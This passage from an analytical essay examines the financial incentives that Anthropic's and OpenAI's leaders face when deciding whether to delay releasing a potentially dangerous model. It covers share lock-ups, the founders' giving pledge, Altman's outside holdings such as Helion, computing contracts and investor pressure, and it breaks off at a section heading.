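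So the prices that matter most to him are those from about May 2027 onwards. This is better than letting him sell at once, since a scandal in January would lower the price before he could sell. But the lock-up is short compared with the time a dangerous model might take to do harm. If Anthropic wrongly cleared a model in April 2027, buyers would reward the launch straight away and the founders could sell in May, while an attacker might need a year or two to turn the model's help into a weapon.

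Up to 3 billion other shares become eligible for sale around the time of the first window, and the research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the stock. A company in that position would badly want a successful launch in the spring.

After two early chances to sell, most employees must also use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. American rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic has set 60 for many of its staff. The plans are meant to prevent insider trading, since an employee who learns that a model has failed a safety test cannot rush to sell before the public finds out. But an employee with a sale already scheduled for June still has a financial reason to hope in May that the model passes.

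After November 2027 the lock-up no longer requires the founders to keep their shares. A founder who keeps only 2 per cent of the original stake still has a vote in the entity through which the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of shareholder votes. Amodei could therefore sell most of his shares and keep his influence over the company, while bearing little of the loss if it failed.

### The pledge to give away 80 per cent

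Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropic causes. Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and Anthropic repeated the promise in its stock-market filing. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' 1.69 billion shares at $99 billion at the latest private price, which made the pledge worth about $79 billion. At the offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

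The pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still open (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects the sense of urgency around AI to make these donors move faster than earlier ones. But he also says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

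If the founders keep their pledge, Amodei would be left with about 48 million shares, and each dollar added to the share price would be worth $48 million to him. The 2 per cent delay would cost him about $94 million instead of $470 million, so it would be easier for him to act on his scruples. If he cared only about his own money, though, the pledge would not change his choice.

He presumably also cares about the other four-fifths, since he promised them to charity. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that the most effective ones save a life for very roughly $5,000. At that rate, the $376 million that the delay would take from his donations could save about 75,000 lives, though the true number would be lower because charities could not absorb tens of billions at a constant cost per life. Most people find a second billion dollars much less useful than the first, but the difference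 is smaller for a donor who thinks in terms of lives saved. Such a donor could therefore be influenced more by money he has pledged than by money he meant to keep, and he would have less reason to distrust the motive because it is generous.

A consistent philanthropist would also count the people a dangerous model might kill, who would outweigh the donations if the disaster were large enough. But the money lost to a delay is visible the same afternoon, while the deaths avoided can only be estimated by multiplying a possible death toll by a small probability that the philanthropist has just had to judge.

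Anthropic has built a similar incentive into its giving. It put 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half from a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the next addition would come when the shares reach about $124.50 and would be worth more than $40 billion. If the shares were at $120, anyone at Anthropic who believes in the fund would have a strong, even admirable, reason not to announce a delay.

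### Would a large owner avoid a disaster?

Defenders of founder ownership have a better argument than a simple calculation of average gains and losses suggests, because a founder with most of his wealth in one company has reason to avoid risks that could ruin it. Amodei would lose almost his whole fortune if Anthropic failed, while an investor who owns a little of every large company would lose little. Most people would pay a good deal to avoid a small chance of losing nearly everything. Economists who study executive pay often worry that managers in this position take fewer risks than shareholders would like.

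A common assumption in economics, that each doubling of his wealth matters equally to him, gives an estimate of the effect. Suppose his shares are worth $21.2 billion and his other wealth is the roughly $280 million he made by selling stock in the offering. To avoid a delay that would lower the value of his shares by 2 per cent, he would accept no more than about a 0.46 per cent chance of ruin, in which the shares become worthless. If he cared only about his average wealth across the possible outcomes, he would accept a 2 per cent chance.

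If a disaster destroyed Anthropic and cost outsiders less than about $4 trillion, Anthropic's chief executive would accept less risk of it than someone who added up everyone's losses. Most accidents anyone has seriously described, including very bad cyberattacks, fall below that figure, so on these assumptions the defenders are right about a wide range of cases. For the disaster that killed five million people, at a cost of $50 trillion, someone who added up everyone's losses would accept a risk of at most about 0.05 per cent, and he would accept ten times as much. Shareholders lose at most what their shares are worth, and the remaining losses fall on the victims or on taxpayers.

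He would also become less cautious as he sold shares. If he sold 29 per cent of them at the same price, he would have $6.4 billion in cash that no disaster at Anthropic could affect, and the risk he would accept would rise from 0.46 to about 1.2 per cent. If he instead donated four-fifths of his shares and had only the $280 million to fall back on, most of his personal wealth would still be at risk, and he would remain cautious out of self-interest, accepting a risk of about 0.7 per cent.

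All this assumes that the disaster would ruin the company. But investigators might never establish which model an attacker had used, or might find that he had used several. Anthropic could then survive with a damaged reputation and its founders would lose a fraction of their wealth, so an owner's fear of ruin does little to prevent harm that nobody can trace.

Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the 2008 financial crisis, and by some measures did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares in advance, and they lost heavily. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues replied by pointing to Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, where the top executives had taken out well over $2 billion in bonuses and share sales in the years before the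 two banks collapsed, which may have made them more willing to gamble. Yet the bankers who kept their shares had a strong financial reason to avoid the crash, and most of them seem not to have seen it coming.

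## Can a chief executive with no shares in the company still have a conflict?

Unlike Amodei and Zuckerberg, who own shares in their companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has almost no wealth tied to his company's value. He owns no OpenAI stock directly. A Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Mint put his 2024 salary at $66,000, and NDTV Profit has since put it at about $76,000. His only known financial tie to OpenAI's valuation is a small indirect holding through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run.

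Judged only by his shares in OpenAI, Altman would be close to the ideal person to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, but his other investments could also create a conflict. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. He is a billionaire through stakes in hundreds of other firms, several of which do business with OpenAI. Most of his critics ask whether he has used OpenAI to enrich those firms. Threshold determinations raise the narrower question of whether owning part of a power company or a chip maker could tilt his judgement of how dangerous a model is.

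### What he owns

Much of what outsiders know about Altman's holdings comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival. Musk accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's founding purpose as a non-profit. He asked for $150 billion in damages and for Altman's removal. When Altman testified in Oakland, California, on 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table gives the main ones.

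| Company | Business | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Nuclear fusion | About $1.7 billion | Electricity agreements in 2024 and 2026 |
| Stripe | Online payments | $633 million | Commercial deal |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing medicine | $258 million | Research partnership |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | Computing deal worth $10 billion |
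| Reddit | Online forums | Sold (worth over $600 million at its 2024 listing) | Data deal worth $200 million |

Nearly two-thirds of the money was in Helion, which has no revenue. The size of a contract is a poor guide to the size of a chief executive's financial interest in it. Cerebras won a $10 billion order, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was about a thousandth of his fortune.

These values are already out of date. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a heated Chinese account of a later Wall Street Journal investigation, puts the Helion stake at about $4.1 billion by June. It also reports that the Cerebras stake had grown more than sixfold, which would make it about $20 million, and that at least ten of Altman's companies had made or were negotiating deals with OpenAI.

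Forbes estimated Altman's entire fortune at $3.1 billion in November, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*, which is less than that figure for Helion alone. Debt might explain part of the gap, since Altman has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a credit line at JPMorgan and invests the borrowed money in other companies. Forbes may also doubt Helion's valuation. Anyone can work out to within a few per cent what Amodei loses when Anthropic's shares fall, but nobody outside Altman's circle can do the equivalent calculation for him.

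### Helion

Altman recruited Helion into Y Combinator and became Helion's chairman in 2015. In 2021 he supplied $375 million of its $500 million funding round, his largest investment at the time. He told the court that he owns about a third of Helion.

In late 2022, Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and he testified that he had vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI signed a first agreement in 2024, which gave it the opportunity to buy Helion's electricity later. Altman said he had recused himself on both sides and had not signed the agreement. OpenAI has never bought or received any power under it. Helion had also said its latest machine was on course to produce more electricity in 2024 than it consumed, but it missed that date.

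A funding round announced in January 2025 valued Helion at $5.4 billion. Altman had asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to take part while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank may have liked Helion's technology, but the OpenAI negotiations also gave it an obvious reason to keep Altman happy.

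By early 2026 Helion was running short of cash. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in a round that would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its last valuation. If he kept the same share, his Helion stake would have gone from about $1.7 billion to around $10 billion on paper. Some OpenAI employees doubted that the technology would work and saw no immediate benefit to OpenAI. According to people the Journal interviewed, some employees stayed out of a Slack channel for discussing the investment because they feared their messages would end up in court.

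OpenAI refused to invest in Helion, but in March it agreed to a contract giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. The talks had started with a proposal to guarantee OpenAI an eighth of Helion's output, with 5 gigawatts by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman left Helion's board that March. He testified that he knew of the second agreement but was not familiar with its details.

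A right to buy commits OpenAI to much less than an order would, but the Journal reported that Helion showed it to investors. In June, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion. Thrive Capital, also a large investor in OpenAI, led the round. The value of Altman's stake therefore more than doubled in about six months, but outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from OpenAI's contract.

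GeekWire reported that when Molo asked Altman what his recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Under that definition, he could suggest the investment, argue for it and still truthfully say he had recused himself from the decision.

His defenders can point out that OpenAI turned down its own chief executive. At the $35 billion price, his stake would have been worth about $6 billion more than it was in June, though other investors might never have paid that price. The refusal is better evidence than anyone's testimony that people at OpenAI could say no to him. But the public doesn't know who refused, and a refusal by the board would be weaker evidence that his subordinates can resist him.

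Altman negotiated OpenAI's 2024 deal with Reddit himself while he owned a large stake in Reddit. He said that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context, and that the board kept final approval of the terms. He called this a "standard corporate recusal". In the summer of 2025 he also proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office had invested, to build data centres in orbit. People close to OpenAI said that December that those talks were no longer active, but the two companies were still discussing a launch agreement in 2026.

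In April 2025, Sam Altman stepped down as chair of Oklo, a nuclear reactor start-up, to avoid a conflict of interest and leave OpenAI free to negotiate with the start-up, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*.

### The directors, Congress and the states

OpenAI's directors had worried about this well before the Helion proposal. When they dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Some of them felt they could not know how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI, because he had not disclosed his start-up holdings. He returned within days. A new board set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts of interest, and tightened the company's policy on them. According to Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about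 potential financial conflicts* (2026), the board never disclosed the committee's findings or the details of the new policy.

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about investments that might inflate the value of companies in which executives hold stakes. He asked for a briefing from a senior OpenAI officer and every document since 2015 on the company's audit committee and conflict policies, with a deadline of 22 May (House Oversight Committee, 2026). No reply from OpenAI or finding by the House committee appears to have become public since.

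Four days after Comer's letter, Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to examine OpenAI's listing documents closely. Early reports named six states, but the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists ten, led by Montana. The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing". They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the shares because pooled funds would have to include such a large company, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

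The commission declined to comment. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing by the end of June. The company has since ruled out going public this year, citing safety. Investors will not get the disclosures that the states asked for until OpenAI publishes a prospectus.

Musk's lawsuit produced the most evidence, but the jury never decided whether Altman had done anything wrong. On 18 May the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* reports that the case is going to appeal.

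Altman denies self-dealing and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his involvement in other companies. His testimony is relevant to what the current board knows, but it does not answer the complaint of the directors who dismissed Altman.

The accusers have interests too. Musk's own AI company competes with OpenAI, Comer supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and all the attorneys general belong to the same party. These interests are a reason to discount the accusers' characterizations, but they do not affect the list of holdings or Altman's own account of what he recused himself from. The account of the $500 million proposal is less certain because it comes from people the Journal did not name.

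### Altman's regret about equity

In September 2024, amid reports that a restructuring would make him a large shareholder, Altman told OpenAI's staff that there were no plans to give him a "giant equity" stake (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*). Two years later he told Vanity Fair that refusing shares had been a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing", that most people do not think about the world that way, and that he wished he had taken the stock (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). At a New York Times conference in November, he said he should have listened to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had urged him to accept equity when they were setting up the company.

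Altman's refusal of a fortune in OpenAI shares made people trust him less because it left them guessing at his motives. When people know that a chief executive wants the share price to rise, they can predict much of what he will do. The attorneys general made a similar complaint in a letter quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, writing that his interests had "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance". Boards of public companies usually try to prevent such misalignment by barring top executives from large outside stakes and paying them in shares.

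Giving Altman OpenAI shares would ease a pension fund's fear that he will spend OpenAI's money on Helion, because he would then bear part of the loss from any bad deal. Shares could be worse for someone relying on OpenAI's safety framework, who has more to fear from a decision-maker who cares too much about OpenAI's value.

Early in 2026 Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, so a delay that took 2 per cent off the company's value would cost him about $600 million. If Altman had accepted a stake that large, as he now wishes he had, he would face the same loss whenever he held back a model. His regret makes sense as a point about investors' trust, but having no stake was probably the better choice for threshold determinations.

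Handing the decision to Brockman would not remove Altman's outside interests from it either, because Brockman owns stakes in two start-ups that Altman has backed and holds a percentage of Altman's family fund.

### From a power company to a launch decision

All the reported cases concern business deals. Neither Musk's lawyers nor Comer nor the attorneys general are known to have accused Altman of clearing a model to help a company he partly owned. But he has more formal power over a launch than he had over the Helion investment. OpenAI could refuse to invest in Helion because someone else made that decision, whereas Altman or his designate has the final say on a threshold determination.

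Altman's holdings could influence a launch most directly through OpenAI's suppliers. Helion hopes to sell electricity to OpenAI, which will need less of it if it releases fewer models or releases them later. Altman has this connection constantly in mind because, according to his testimony, he spends "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing power for OpenAI, and until March 2026 he did so while sitting on Helion's board.

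But a few months' delay to one model should hardly move the price of a fusion company. Helion's first commercial plant is due to supply Microsoft from 2028, and OpenAI's option runs to 2035. If a delay cost OpenAI 2 per cent of its value, and Altman's stakes in Helion, Stripe and Retro, together worth about $5 billion, fell by 0.2 per cent, he would lose about $10 million. If they fell by the full 2 per cent, he would lose about $100 million, a sixth of Brockman's loss. By comparison, the Helion round he proposed could have added more than $8 billion to his fortune. An executive swayed by these stakes would have far more reason to interfere in OpenAI's purchasing than in its safety tests.

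The chief executive's stakes in companies that use OpenAI's models give him a more specific interest, though a smaller one. Retro Biosciences, which he partly owns, works with OpenAI on biology. If OpenAI's safeguards block advanced biology questions, the models become less useful to companies like Retro. OpenAI could exempt laboratories that it has vetted, and then Retro would lose little. But the conflict would move to the decision about whom to exempt, where a start-up he partly owns has an unfair advantage even if he never mentions it.

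Altman's holdings would matter most if a safety decision slowed the whole industry. When OpenAI alone delays a model, customers can go to a rival whose data centres also need electricity, so Helion may lose nothing. In this respect he is less conflicted than a chief executive who owns shares in his own company, because his returns depend less on which AI company wins. A general slowdown could hurt Helion, since investors value it partly for the electricity they expect data centres to need. If governments limited the training of the largest models and Helion's price fell by 30 per cent, Altman would lose about $1.2 billion. His stakes therefore give him a stronger reason to resist an industry-wide pause, or a finding alarming enough to provoke one, than to rush any particular release.

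OpenAI's August warning about Astra was a small test of this. In November investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in the spring. They may have read the warning as a sign of how capable the model was. Altman has also called for more caution across the industry, and told the November conference that the race between companies is "a bad thing", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. In September he said that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace, as Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported. Such statements are easy to make, but one would not expect them from a man whose main concern was the price of his energy shares.

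Altman could also have a private reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI's investors. Thrive has invested in both OpenAI and Helion, which has no revenue and will probably need to raise more money. If a long delay at OpenAI angered Thrive, Altman might also worry about Helion's next funding round. His credit line adds another financial risk. Lenders who accept shares as security can usually demand more security when the shares fall, so a general drop in the price of AI-related start-ups could force him to sell at a bad time. The terms of the loan are not public, and there is no recorded case of either happening.

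Money may not be Altman's strongest interest. When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", then added that he wanted to leave a mark on the world and have its most interesting and impactful job. Thompson's definition covers any secondary interest, including the wish to keep such a job. According to the Journal, some shareholders have privately suggested Taylor as a replacement, although OpenAI's leaders and largest investors say they support Altman. A chief executive who thinks he might lose his job over a long pause has a reason to find a model safe, even if he owns nothing. Altman would still have this interest if he sold all his start-up shares.

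Altman's outside stakes could affect a launch decision indirectly, through what OpenAI agrees to buy. A company that has ordered large amounts of electricity and computing power has to pay for them whether or not its newest model is on sale, so a purchase made under a conflict of interest one year can make it more expensive to delay a launch for good reason the next. The link is currently weak, because OpenAI has a right to buy Helion's power but no known obligation to do so, and Altman's share of Cerebras is tiny. OpenAI's largest computing bills go to companies such as Microsoft, which Reuters did not name among the holdings on Molo's list.

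## What do revenue targets, fundraising and computing bills add to the cost of delay?

A chief executive who owned no shares would still have to pay the company's computing bills. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), Anthropic owes its suppliers about $69.8 billion for the year from October 2026, or $191 million a day. Its revenue in the three months to September was slightly less, at $184 million a day. Very little of this money belongs to the chief executive, but it affects how long the company can comfortably keep a finished model off the market.

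### Anthropic's computing contracts

Anthropic published its latest quarterly results on 2 November 2026 in an amended stock-market filing. Revenue was $16,956 million, up from $11,555 million in the previous quarter and $1,382 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity reserved years ahead, and on a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations.

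Anthropic has a sensible reason to sign long contracts, and it has signed $895.4 billion of them, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Reports on the October version of the filing gave totals from about $450 billion, for cloud agreements lasting seven to ten years, to about $800 billion for everything. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that reporters had to piece the total together because Anthropic had left its table of obligations blank. The terms of the largest contracts below come from Rijo, from a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the filing, and from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

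| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Payable whatever the usage |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | About $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, into 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Payable whatever the usage, to April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | To 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Payable whatever the usage |

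Anthropic could avoid paying about $213.8 billion of the total, which covers arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met. Verdict reported that either side could end the original SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice. The remaining $680 billion or so is hard to avoid. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under agreements with no fixed price.

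### The price of four weeks

If a new model brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, it would earn about $37 million a day at last quarter's rate, and holding it back for four weeks would cost about $1 billion. The fifth is an assumption, since Anthropic does not publish sales by model. Over the same four weeks, Anthropic would owe about $5.4 billion under its contracts. The cloud agreements alone, at $450 billion over seven to ten years, average $123 million to $176 million a day.

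Anthropic owes the $5.4 billion whether or not it releases the model, so that sum is not part of the cost of delay. The contracts still raise the cost of delay, because they stop Anthropic from cutting its computing bill while the model is off the market. If it rented all its computers by the hour, it could hand some of them back. Computing and infrastructure cost it $9.9 billion last quarter, or 58 per cent of revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If those costs rose and fell exactly with sales, the four-week delay would save about $600 million and the net loss would be about $430 million. With fixed contracts, Anthropic would save nothing and lose the full $1 billion. The true difference is smaller, because much of the computing goes to research, and Anthropic could let some of its short-term rentals lapse.

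Anthropic could also use the idle machines to run older models. It told investors that it has consistently had more customer demand than computers to serve it. If older models took up half of the spare capacity at the same prices, the loss would fall to about $500 million.

The loss could also exceed $1 billion if the delay slowed the company's growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent last quarter. If a four-week delay set that growth back by four weeks, revenue on any later day would be about 11 per cent lower than otherwise, a loss of nearly $2 billion a quarter even at the company's present size. That is an upper limit while growth stays at this pace, because sales of the company's other models would not all stop growing.

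All these sums are small beside Anthropic's market value, which Hindustan Times put at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting employees' options and restricted shares. A loss of $1 billion is about 0.07 per cent of that, and Amodei's share of the loss would be less than $20 million. The 2 per cent fall assumed in the earlier examples would be about $30 billion, and lost sales of $37 million a day would take more than two years to reach that amount. A short delay could cause a fall that large only if investors took it as bad news about the company's future.

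### Investors who pay for future models

Investors might well question a chief executive who holds back a model that is ready for sale, because they have paid mostly for revenue that the company has yet to earn. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about 43 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. In May, private investors had valued it at $965 billion, and analysts at PitchBook (2026) calculated that it would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify that price. Even the lower figure is five times its present annual rate. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, said in a funding announcement that Claude's latest advances had put Anthropic in a position "to lead the next phase of AI innovation".

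Some investors also release their money in stages. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in April Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, $30 billion of which depended on milestones. Amazon had committed up to $20 billion more, also dependent on milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Neither report describes the milestones. If any of them are targets for revenue or usage, a model Anthropic holds back will not help meet them.

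Google and Amazon sell Anthropic its computers, own large stakes in it and sell its models to their cloud customers, but they also sell models that compete with Claude. A delay would hurt them as shareholders but might help them as rivals, so it's hard to say which way they would push. The $50 billion they still had to pay has become less important to Anthropic since it listed, because its reserves are now several times larger.

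### Customers and staff who can leave

Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, so they can switch to another company's model without waiting for a subscription to end. Large customers often have contracts, but Anthropic warned investors that some of them could cut their spending or stop. No customer provided more than 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the top five together provided about 25 per cent, according to Financial Express. Cloud marketplaces run by other companies, which sell rival models alongside Claude, brought in 48 per cent of revenue in the first half of the year.

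Each of Anthropic's top five customers provides about 5 per cent of its revenue on average, or $9 million a day at last quarter's rate. If one of them left for good because a model was late, the lost revenue would exceed the $1 billion of delayed sales within about four months. A chief executive deciding whether to wait would probably worry more about losing such a customer than about the sales missed during the delay.

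Last quarter gave some evidence that customers respond to model quality. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, and Mowshowitz put this down partly to users' disappointment with several of its models at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expects growth to recover with the newer Claude Opus 5.5. But growth rates also tend to fall as a company gets bigger, and Nolan (2026) found in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. So it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the models.

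Employees' shares also put pressure on a chief executive to avoid delay. Anthropic grew from about 940 staff at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, recruiting largely with shares. The average employee stake is about $72 million at Anthropic and almost $126 million at OpenAI, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in *What Will You Do With All That Money?* (Battelle, 2026), though averages for Anthropic vary with the share price and with whom the analyst counts. If a long delay lowers the share price, new offers look less generous and rivals can hire people away more easily. Even a chief executive with no shares would have to worry about losing researchers, because the company can't build or test models without them.

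Anthropic has tried to hire people who would accept a financial loss. It asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. One anonymous candidate wrote that they would not be happy, and most people would probably feel the same. Candidates answer before they own any shares, so their answers may not predict how they will behave when they own $72 million of them.

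### OpenAI's bills

OpenAI publishes much less about its finances because it has not yet listed its shares. Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which would average about $480 million a day. In February 2026 CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The Information, also citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion more than it took in by the end of 2029. Five months later The Information reported that OpenAI had raised that forecast by $111 billion for the period to 2030.

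OpenAI has said that its annualised revenue, roughly one month's sales multiplied by twelve, passed $20 billion in 2025. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September 2026 that the figure had grown 20 per cent between June and July, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). Later estimates, from unnamed sources, are several times the 2025 figure.

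If the spending forecasts are roughly right, OpenAI will have to keep raising money for years, and in each round it will have to convince investors that its next model is worth funding. Investors' conditions may also matter more at OpenAI. Amazon promised it up to $50 billion in February 2026, but made $35 billion of that conditional. The Information reported, again from unnamed sources, that the conditions could include a stock-market listing. Altman said of his decision not to list this year that "we don't feel pressure on that". That decision would have been much harder if OpenAI had feared running out of cash.

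### Reasons to wait

Anthropic is in little danger of running out of cash and could survive a four-week delay. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the listing brought in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times. That makes about $226 billion, although it would have to repay anything it borrowed. The Tribune reports that about $447.5 billion of the contracted spending falls before December 2030. If Anthropic's revenue never grew again, its sales and reserves would still cover that spending, with about $67 billion left over for four years of salaries and everything else. That would be tight, and the share price would collapse well before the four years were up.

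A serious accident could cost far more than a delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the harm from a catastrophic incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. If four more weeks of safety work cost $1 billion in sales, and we count only the company's losses and not the harm to victims, the delay would pay for itself by lowering the chance of an accident that destroys the company by more than about one in 1,500. For an accident that wipes out a tenth of the company's value, the figure is about one in 150.

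Smaller legal bills can also exceed the cost of a delay. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic paid the first $450 million in August 2026, according to AllMind.

Buyers may also reward caution. Nolan wrote in June that businesses favour Anthropic partly because of its focus on safety. But nobody seems to have measured how many customers an AI company loses after a safety failure. The warnings in Anthropic's filing are no substitute for such a measurement, because lawyers write them to protect the company from lawsuits. One of the warnings also weakens the financial case for care. Anthropic said that a serious incident at any AI developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring in sweeping regulation (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A careful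 company would therefore still be harmed by some of its rivals' accidents, which its own caution could not prevent.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Raising money from the public can also make a company more candid. American law lets shareholders sue a company that hides important risks when it sells them shares, so Anthropic had good reason to disclose anything that might later force it to slow down. In the November amendment, it added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In June, it had judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this research threshold. Investors who bought at $83 had the November warning, so a finding that a model has crossed the threshold should surprise them less, and cost the company less, than it otherwise would.

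On the first page of the prospectus, Anthropic also reminds investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh more than their financial interests. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This disclosure could make a costly delay easier to defend in court. But Anthropic did not promise that its purpose would take priority over investors' financial interests, and it said it could not assure investors that it would achieve that purpose, as L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) pointed out.

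Mowshowitz thought that the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is a fair reading of the tone, since a company selling $80 billion of shares wants to sound like a good investment. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, objected to the offer itself. He told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology could outpace its safety measures. If Hsu is right, the listing has given the company enough money to delay, but also many new shareholders who bought in expecting any delay to be short.

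### What any chief executive would face

If Amodei gave away all his shares tomorrow, a four-week delay would still cost Anthropic about $1 billion. Other shareholders already bear about 98 per cent of that loss. Any successor would also face the same computing bills, customers who might leave, investors' milestones and staff shareholdings. Giving away his shares would remove Amodei's own financial loss from a fall in the share price, which could be much larger than his part of the lost sales.

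A successor to Amodei might even feel more pressure from the company's losses than he does. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of ordinary shareholder votes, so disappointed investors cannot vote them out, although a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. A hired manager with a flat salary and no such votes could lose the job after a few bad quarters. Altman is closer to that position than Amodei because he has almost no stake in OpenAI's value and no controlling vote, and OpenAI will probably need its investors' money for longer than Anthropic will.

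## Is pressure from rivals a conflict of interest or a legitimate reason?

Chief executives who rush to release a model because a rival is close behind may want to protect their company's sales, or they may believe the public will be in more danger if a less careful rival gets ahead. An executive who acts only on the second reason seems to have no conflict of interest. But both reasons support the same decision, so outsiders can't easily tell which one the executive acted on.

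### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

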